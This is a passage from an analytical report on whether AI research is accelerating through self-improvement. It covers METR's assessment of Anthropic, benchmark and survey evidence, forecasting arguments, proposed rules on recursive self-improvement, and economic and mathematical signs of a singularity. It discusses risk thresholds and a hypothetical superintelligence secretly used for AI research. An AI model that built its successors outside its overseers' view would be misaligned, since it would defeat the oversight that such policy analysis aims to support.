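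Nobody has measured the actual figure, so this is a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later said that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a more than ninefold rise. Even fourfold is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and engineering is only part of research.

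The shortfall is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms now become ten times as efficient every year. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7%, below the 9% estimate. Research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and each point of ability seems to be adding more than the last. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself over that period, but poor evidence of whether it will do so in the next.

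Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. If training has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, progress on that stage could accelerate until the stage needs almost no computing power, but total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check. AI might therefore become superhuman at improving algorithms while lagging at work that is hard to grade, in which case the feedback would not by itself produce a superintelligence.

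In a note on the paper for METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, two of the paper's authors write that they find no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A spurt could also change a lot before it ended. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number rises only slightly above 1 and falls back below it well before AI reaches the human level. The progress made in the meantime remains, so superintelligence arrives after about 25 years instead of 96.

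## Measuring how far AI now builds its successors

A few companies hold most of the evidence on whether AI research compounds. Benchmark scores can rise because of hiring or because of AI assistance, so an outsider needs to know whether progress has sped up and how much of the speed-up AI caused. Even that would not prove that the gains compound, because a good tool can speed up work just once.

A laboratory could test this directly by having half its research teams go back to last year's models for six months, then comparing what the two halves discovered. A company racing its competitors is unlikely to slow down half its staff, so evaluators have to work from records and interviews.

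### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

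METR did not have full access. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. A well-specified task is one that a program or a language model can grade, such as fixing a bug so that the tests pass, unlike choosing which experiment is worth running.

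### What the benchmark figures can show

The public part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score behind the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) puts the newer trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before.

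METR's 95% confidence interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so errors in the scores are unlikely to have produced all of it. But as Brinsa points out, the interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score, and treats the choice of models and the method for turning test results into index points as fixed. When METR changed such choices, including an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would leave almost no speed-up to explain. The wider range is therefore a better guide to what the benchmarks alone can establish.

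Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the later rise looks steeper than it was and 1.4 is nearer the truth. METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores distort the comparison and 1.9 is the better figure. The published numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

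The benchmarks are also becoming less useful as models approach full marks. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### A jump, a new pace or a late start

One unusually good model can make a line through the scores steeper. For Anthropic, that model was Mythos Preview, which staff were using by March 2026. Soon after it appeared, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its lead over the trend might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might be catching up after lagging or might have made a one-off increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, a hint that it was about five times as large.

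METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a single jump at Mythos followed by the old pace fits the public models alone, but not the unreleased models for which METR also had scores. There could still have been both a jump and a faster pace afterwards. When dprkay refitted the graph to allow a jump, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the faster pace began ten weeks after staff got Mythos. This is one person's refit of a noisy graph, but it suggests that a jump accounts for only part of the 1.9-fold acceleration.

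The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in November 2026. OpenAI's pace on the public index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI assistance for that speedup, because coding agents were still too weak. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled a year later. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

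METR's account overlaps with this one, since METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The two accounts differ over what is sustaining the pace now, which OpenAI's progress could help test. OpenAI had its speed-up from reasoning before Anthropic did, and it also has coding agents. If AI assistance is now the main cause at Anthropic, OpenAI's pace should rise a second time without any comparable new training method.

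### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. The present pace would then be about 1.7 times what it would be without AI.

METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

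Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say that it had relied on redacted evidence but could not show that evidence, and wrote that readers must trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

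The redactions hide the reasons for the 80%, the figure that a claim about a self-improvement loop most depends on. They matter less for the 1.9, because an outsider can redraw the benchmark graph, as dprkay did, and argue about the number.

Outside access changed what the public knows about Anthropic's estimate. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which also read the private version, calculated from it that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a report for the Associated Press, quote METR's view that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic said in the private version that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so "not yet" was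 defensible, but readers of the public version would hardly have guessed how close the figure was to 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but says those models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. METR (2026) had also agreed with the February report that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate, partly because the staff survey was small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

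### Code, polls and the work Claude leads

Anthropic publishes its own measures, the best known being the share of its code that Claude writes. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that this share was above 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing the company's securities filing, that the share was over 90% by September.

The share shows that engineers have changed how they work, but it is a poor measure of how fast research is going. A line of routine testing code counts the same as a line that changes how a model learns. The share also cannot pass 100%, so it would stop rising even if progress kept accelerating. And engineers now have Claude do work that they would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The fixes were useful, but the engineer in charge thought they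 would have taken a person four years, and nobody had considered them worth that much time.

The amount of code engineers merge is no better as a measure of research progress. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and more than 45 times as much by the third quarter, according to the same filing. If research sped up in proportion to code, Anthropic's progress would have become more than five times faster in a single quarter.

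Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, still uses the eightfold figure to estimate how much coding agents have raised researchers' output. If an engineer spends half the day coding and half deciding what to build, and every project needs the same mix, then making coding instant would let the engineer finish at most twice as many projects and write at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that the mix has changed, and that people are producing more code for each hour they spend deciding. On standard economic assumptions, and if a line of code is worth as much as before, Kwa finds that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output.

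Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about the value of the code is the weakest part. One person who replied to Kwa reported a different experience in product work, where people test more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before. If that holds more widely, most of the extra code would come from failed ideas that took less effort to test. Those failures have some value, but much less than eight times as many lines would suggest.

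Polls of staff have a similar problem. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic researchers reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, the average in informal polls where staff voted with emoji was about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Controlled trials would be better, but they are getting harder to run. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they used AI (METR 2026). Its later trial suffered from selection effects after METR cut the pay, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR believes developers now gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but its data give only weak evidence of how much.

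The share of work that AI leads is a more useful measure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. Claude models did the rating, so the figure needs an outside check. It also measures how much work people delegate, not how much faster the work gets done. If that 26% used to take 26% of everyone's time and now took none, the remaining work would still take 74% of the original time, so research and development would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would also have to speed up much of the work that people still lead.

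In Anthropic's tests of research skill, Claude Opus 4 sped up a small training program about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold a year later. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The evidence on judgement is thinner. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked models what to do next. Another Claude model preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for an earlier model five months before. Because Anthropic had picked moments where people chose badly, the result is better evidence that the models are improving than that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

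Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good directions, because each person can steer far more work. That is not enough, because the gain compounds only if better models keep reducing the part that people do or keep making the research itself more productive. If choosing directions takes a tenth of a researcher's time, handing over the rest brings a one-time tenfold gain, as it did in the economy where a tenth of the work needed people.

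### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra (2026) draws a much bigger conclusion from METR's figures in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She starts from a doubled pace and infers how much AI must be helping each researcher.

Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. Call their earlier growth rates c and m. If total progress has doubled while training compute grows as before, the new rate for algorithms, m′, must satisfy

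c + m′ = 2(c + m), so m′/m = 2 + c/m

If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithms must now improve three times as fast. If compute contributed half as much as algorithms, the figure is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments hasn't changed, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now speeds up researchers about tenfold, as if they had ten days to work for every day that passes. This is close to the figure of 12 from the staff polls.

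The two polls allow a rough check. If compute and algorithms contribute equally, and if we ignore that easy ideas get used up, a labour gain of 4 in March implies overall progress at (1 + √4)/2, or 1.5, times the old pace, and a gain of 12 in October implies about 2.2 times. This resembles dprkay's reading, in which the pace was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. The polls asked different people in different ways, so the match is at most suggestive. But a pace that rose during the year would be better evidence of a loop than a single doubling.

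Cotra then makes a naive projection in which better AI keeps speeding up researchers, the acceleration compounds, and superintelligence arrives within a year. This assumes that the doubling is real and mostly due to AI, and that labour stays as useful as it is now. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If experiments turn out to be hard to replace, going from ten to a hundred times the labour will bring much less than the square-root rule predicts.

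Cotra's point about easy ideas also weakens the projection. Human staff cannot grow much faster than before, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to keep the pace doubled. A laboratory's models could therefore become more and more helpful while its rate of progress stayed constant, and METR's comparison of two periods cannot rule that out. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which supports Cotra, but Anthropic redacted the details. The calculation makes a severalfold gain in labour credible but gives much less support to any particular date for superintelligence.

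### Naam's case for diminishing returns

Six weeks before METR published, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies. But he argues that laboratories have kept up the pace only by spending exponentially more, that ideas get harder to find, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain that pace. He also argues that large gains on benchmarks lead to much smaller gains in real research.

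Naam's case assumes that the feedback measured so far is a fair guide to the feedback from stronger models. It also relies on there being no sign of acceleration, a premise that METR's assessment weakens considerably. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Naam acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing so too.

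His central claim still stands, though. The feedback equations showed that a loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace, and METR did not measure whether each advance leads to a bigger one. But the size of the shortfall is doubtful. The rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues implied that the loop would become self-sustaining if its strength increased by less than a factor of two. The two calculations may define strength differently, but a shortfall of less than twofold could disappear within a few generations of models, whereas a tenfold one might last for many years.

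### Fixed models in an improving series

METR's graph records a series of models, and each point is a separate model or an early version of one. METR's finding does not require any released model to have changed after training. A model can therefore stay fixed in use, as a pre-built superintelligence would, and still be part of a loop that improves.

A model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it, so METR dated unreleased models from when most Anthropic employees gained access. Someone who watches only product launches will learn of each model late and may never learn of some.

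People choose the research directions at Anthropic, but AI probably supplies most of the recent speed-up. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the next model will raise the pace again. Anthropic and its models plausibly form a self-improving system, but the case that this improvement is self-sustaining is weak.

### Rules keyed to self-improvement

Anthropic has tied one of its safety commitments to this kind of measurement. By Cotra's account, the policy that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company reaches it if it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

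In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. That is arguable on the estimate of 1.9, which is close to 2, but not on the estimate of 1.4. The answer also depends on the baseline. If Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025, doubling its own pace is an easier test than doubling the best pace anyone had sustained. Outsiders can't settle the matter as long as the company decides which evidence to publish.

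In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace and wrote that recursive self-improvement, by which he means AI's growing ability to build its next generation, "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed industry-wide legislation that includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

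Such a wait would slow the loop but not stop it, because the developer could keep using the previous model for research. Suppose the old model has research running at twice the original pace and the new one would raise it to three times. A 90-day wait would then lose about three months of progress at the original pace. The main benefit would be time to test the new model before it affects its successor. A developer could avoid the wait by building a series of models, each slightly stronger than the last, unless the law compared each one with the last model that had completed a wait.

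The table applies both rules to a superintelligence whose weights never change.

| How it arises and what it does | Anthropic's threshold | Amodei's wait |
|---|---|---|
| People build it with a far bigger training run; it does no AI research | Misses it, because the extra progress comes from compute | Misses it, because it helps build nothing |
| Earlier models do much of the work of building it; it does no AI research | Applies if their help doubles the pace | Applies to the earlier models only |
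| It helps to design a successor | Applies once the pace doubles | Applies before that work starts |
| It rewrites its own scaffold but builds no successor | Applies if the gains double the pace | Unclear, unless the law treats a new scaffold as a new model |

The first case is the purest pre-built superintelligence, and both rules would allow it. Its owners could run millions of copies and transform an economy without triggering a test of how fast AI is improving. They could also secretly put it to work on AI research later, and a regulator would need people inside the company to find out. Other parts of Amodei's plan would cover such a machine even if it never did AI research. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block dangerous training, all of which would apply because of what a system can do.

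## Looking for signs of a singularity in discoveries and output

A pre-built superintelligence that did no AI research would not show up in measurements of how fast AI improves. If it caused a singularity, the evidence would be in its effects outside AI research. Researchers would make discoveries much faster, the economy would grow much faster, and forecasters would no longer be able to predict what comes next. An observer could check for these effects without knowing whether any machine had improved itself.

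Each sign needs a threshold, because even ordinary technology speeds some things up a little. The growth threshold in the table comes from the economist William Nordhaus, and the other two are judgements. A tenfold rise in the rate of discovery would produce a decade's worth of results every year.

| Sign | Threshold | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Faster discovery | People or machines solve problems from lists drawn up in advance at ten times the old rate, in several unrelated fields, for several years | More people may be looking, or they may be clearing a backlog that will run out |
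| Faster growth | Output grows by 20% a year for long enough to double | Spending on AI counts as output even if the AI turns out to be useless, while free benefits do not count |
| Failed forecasts | Forecasts stay unreliable after forecasters have corrected for their past errors | Forecasts that are always too slow can look like an inability to forecast |

### Bugs, theorems and algorithms

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) covers the first sign up to August. METR plotted every public record of discoveries it could find and looked for a change of pace around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

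The clearest change was in cybersecurity, where researchers look for flaws that attackers could use.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

At an annual rate, reports rose about 11-fold for OpenSSL and eightfold for cURL, but less than threefold for Firefox and Microsoft. Many of the new finds are minor. In cURL, 22 of the 36 were of low severity. Attackers do not seem to be using many more flaws than before. One database recorded 45% more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. However, exploitation can come months or years later.

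Disclosures of serious software flaws have also risen. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity published by notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. But companies have spent heavily on finding them, and METR notes that Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for this work. Old code contains a limited number of flaws, so part of the surge may be AI clearing a one-time backlog.

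In mathematics, METR found a likely acceleration that was hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 new papers in combinatorics in July, up from 377 in January, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. Lists of open problems are a better guide. Mathematicians had been solving just under two problems a year from a list of 100 kept by Ben Green. In about eight months after Green revised the list in December 2025, people and AI systems solved two more and half of a third, roughly double the old rate. Solutions to a longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős also increased in 2026, but the rate had already jumped in 2024 for reasons METR could not explain.

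METR followed seven long-running records of progress in algorithms and found no clear acceleration. One was the strength of the chess program Stockfish, which has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 and is still improving at that rate. METR found the lack of acceleration puzzling, because one team had reported in January that a simple AI system advanced the record on all five optimisation problems it tried. AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. They may also have spent less on such problems than on finding flaws, or AI may be worse at solving them.

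### Four thousand problems and one model

METR's study came out just before the most dramatic results in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems, and mathematicians solved one in the next 26 years. AI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. This rate is far more than ten times the old one, but it is based on only two events, and only four problems remain.

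OpenAI's October release is better evidence because it shows how often the model failed as well as succeeded. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group represents one problem that the model solved or made progress on, that is about 9% of the problems.

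People did little while the model worked. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports the company's estimate that each result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. At that rate, one copy running continuously could have produced all 372 results in less than seven weeks. If failures took as long as successes, one copy could have worked through all 4,000 problems in about 16 months, and a hundred copies could have done so in five days.

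Three hours of ordinary use is about what it takes to run a finished model, so OpenAI probably did not retrain the model between problems. Outsiders cannot confirm that the weights stayed fixed, because the company has not released the model. If they did stay fixed, this is the closest anyone has come to a trial of a pre-built superintelligence, though in only one subject. The model would have produced hundreds of research results without learning from one problem to the next, and more copies would have produced them sooner.

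People still chose the problems, trained the model and checked its answers, and METR points out that a generic prompt can hide the expertise this took. OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof might contain errors.

The model needed so little help because OpenAI had moved to stronger systems during the year. In February its staff worked with the models by hand on First Proof, a set of ten research questions with unpublished answers, and OpenAI (2026) judged at least five of the ten attempts probably correct. By July it believed that an unreleased model could handle such questions with a simple prompting strategy, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. In August a model called Astra solved ten problems that had been open for a decade or more. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing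 Math Problems* puts the computing cost at about $2,000 and reports that a computer had checked every step. A fixed model can therefore explain the burst in October, but much of the progress since February came from successor models.

OpenAI could find out how long such a burst lasts by giving the same model more time on the roughly 3,600 problems where it made no progress. If it kept finding solutions, then an unchanged model could still produce more discoveries. The October results would look like the clearing of a backlog of problems that happened to be within the model's reach if the solutions soon stopped.

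The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, needed much more human guidance. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November after working on it with Claude. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude had reached an earlier result with less expert help. According to Anthropic, quoted in METR's August study, a staff member who was not a mathematician prompted Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. The full proof came from working with an expert, which suggests the expert mattered, although Anthropic may also have used a stronger version of Claude by November.

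### Whether upheaval in one field is enough

None of the definitions of a singularity applies to a single field, so a change in mathematics alone would not meet them, even though mathematicians may feel that their affairs as they knew them have ended. Von Neumann's phrase, as Ulam reported it, was about human affairs in general. Vinge's definition requires a mind greater than the human mind, and a model that outdoes mathematicians at proofs could still be poor at other work. The proofs don't meet the core sense either, because producing them did not involve designing a better machine.

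Chalmers's remark that people care about explosions in particular capacities comes closest to allowing a singularity in one field. But the October results show a high level of ability at proving theorems, not better provers building better provers. Go players went through a similar upheaval in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and life outside the game continued as before.

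What happened in mathematics would be stronger evidence of a general change if it spread to other fields. Algorithms are a good place to look, because they are close to mathematics and useful to almost every industry. If METR's seven flat records started rising together, that would be much better evidence than another famous theorem.

### Nordhaus's six tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) defines the singularity as a boundary beyond which improvements in computing make the whole economy grow faster and faster. Whether the economy can cross it depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs to production. Suppose computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If firms respond by using 1.25% more of it per worker, they spend a growing share of their money on the input that is improving fastest, so growth speeds up. If they use only 0.5% more, that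 share shrinks, and eventually even very rapid progress in computing adds little to growth.

A simulation in Nordhaus's 2017 draft uses the figure of 1.25, a constant workforce, and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth rises slowly for decades and exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model therefore needs steady improvement in computing but no machine that improves itself at a growing rate. A superintelligence of fixed ability could drive this growth if the computers running it kept getting cheaper.

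Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether this process is under way. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks three of them, along with other indicators. The table compares the verdicts in the 2017 draft with the July 2026 readings in the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

| Test | Nordhaus, 2017 draft | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked, because it is hard to measure |
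| Productivity growth is rising | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes | Yes, on its old trend |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Not tracked, because automation could push the ratio either way |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Yes | Yes, though computing equipment is only back at its level of the early 2000s |
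| Official figures hide rapid productivity growth | No | Not tracked, because regular estimates are hard to find |

The positive results were weak. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. Nordhaus calculated that if the share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years.

Of Stanford's 12 indicators, six are neutral, four give mild evidence of a transformation and two give strong evidence. The lab concludes that there is "no decisive evidence". It compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so a share that has risen slowly for decades can score as strong evidence without any recent change in its trend. Both of the strong indicators continue a long-running rise.

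Economic figures might also give little warning. In Nordhaus's example of automating an aircraft, going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. As long as one pilot is still needed, the statistics look like those for any other useful machine.

A fixed superintelligence might pass the 20% threshold and still fail some of these tests. In the worked example of an economy that copies its workers, the growth rate of output jumped once and then stayed at 40% a year.

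### What AI has added to GDP so far

Growth of 20% a year doubles an economy in just under four years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year for the whole world, a rate that doubles output in about two years and eight months. AI's measured effect on growth is tiny compared with either rate.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. He finds that the building boom had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6% when the accompanying rise in the stock market is included. Since the boom began in mid-2024, the 0.6% figure amounts to roughly a quarter of a percentage point of extra growth a year.

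The effect is small because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Spending on data centres and their computers rose above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imports, which add nothing to US output. Furman's estimate excludes any productivity gain from using AI. He sees some signs of such a gain but calls them "debatable and not large". In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects so far and attribute most of the recent pickup in productivity to causes that came before generative AI.

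A much bigger figure circulated a year earlier, in October 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of that year. The two figures measure different things. The 92% comes from adding up spending, with imports subtracted elsewhere in the accounts. It doesn't account for what would have happened without that investment, and Furman thought at the time that lower interest rates and cheaper electricity might have made up about half of the lost growth.

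The newer estimate could be too low. Furman writes in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses and can understate them. But even if AI's effect were ten times as large, growth would still be far below 20%.

GDP is also the wrong measure for some purposes. It counts a data centre as soon as somebody builds it, whether or not anyone finds a use for it, while a proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing because nobody buys it. GDP showed none of what happened in mathematics in 2026, and someone judging by the mathematics alone would have expected a very different economy.

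### Being too slow and being unable to predict

The Event Horizon school expects minds better than ours to make the future impossible to foresee. Forecasts made just before the surprises of 2026 offer a partial test. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts and found that most predicted slower progress than occurred.

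Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. The largest error was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Clay Institute's until about 2054, some 28 years later than it did.

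Errors like these do not by themselves make events unpredictable. If something always happens in half the time forecasters expect, they can halve their estimates. Events become unpredictable only when the errors vary so much in direction or size that no correction helps.

By that standard, AI's progress has been fairly predictable. Todd found that in his early forecasts he had wrongly assumed progress would partly return to its slower pace from before 2024. He had also misjudged how scores rise, since going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but predictably so, and what they promised in six months usually arrived in six to 18. *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers thought extreme, was one of the most accurate forecasts, with events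 moving 70–90% as fast as it described.

Famous mathematical problems are the strongest evidence for the other side. Todd himself gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas, and no trend line showed how wide it was. In July 2025, at least one person, Eric Schmidt, did predict the breakthrough, but with enough forecasters, someone will usually be right.

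Todd's scoring is limited because he is grading himself over a short period, and most of the questions concern test scores and revenue, which tend to follow trends. The Event Horizon claim is instead about what a superhuman mind would do. Forecasters could expect AI to score highly in mathematics and still not know which theorems it would prove or how, just as nobody could foresee Deep Blue's moves.

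Although people who follow AI have tended to expect too little of the technology, the boldest of them have overestimated its effect on output. Kurzweil expected growth to accelerate, but the Foundation for American Innovation notes that US growth stayed near its trend. It passed 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of a housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Most of the forecasters Todd scored correctly expected no large effect on GDP or jobs by now.

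### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan offer an explanation for that gap in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They consider advanced AI transformative but argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than AI's abilities will. Two of them made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects.

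*The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) relays an example from medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. After that, a regulator has to approve the drug, hospitals have to buy it and doctors have to learn when to prescribe it. A better AI shortens the search but changes little else. If most of the economy works like this, whether a superintelligence improves itself makes little difference to the pace of change, because a more capable system would still have to wait for the same trials.

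Kapoor and colleagues contrast their view with one they attribute to many AI company leaders, that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. A more modest reply is that AI workers could bypass some institutions. An established company that adopts AI has to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures, often against the wishes of people whose jobs are at risk. A new company staffed almost entirely by AI would have few people to retrain, and could trade with other companies like it.

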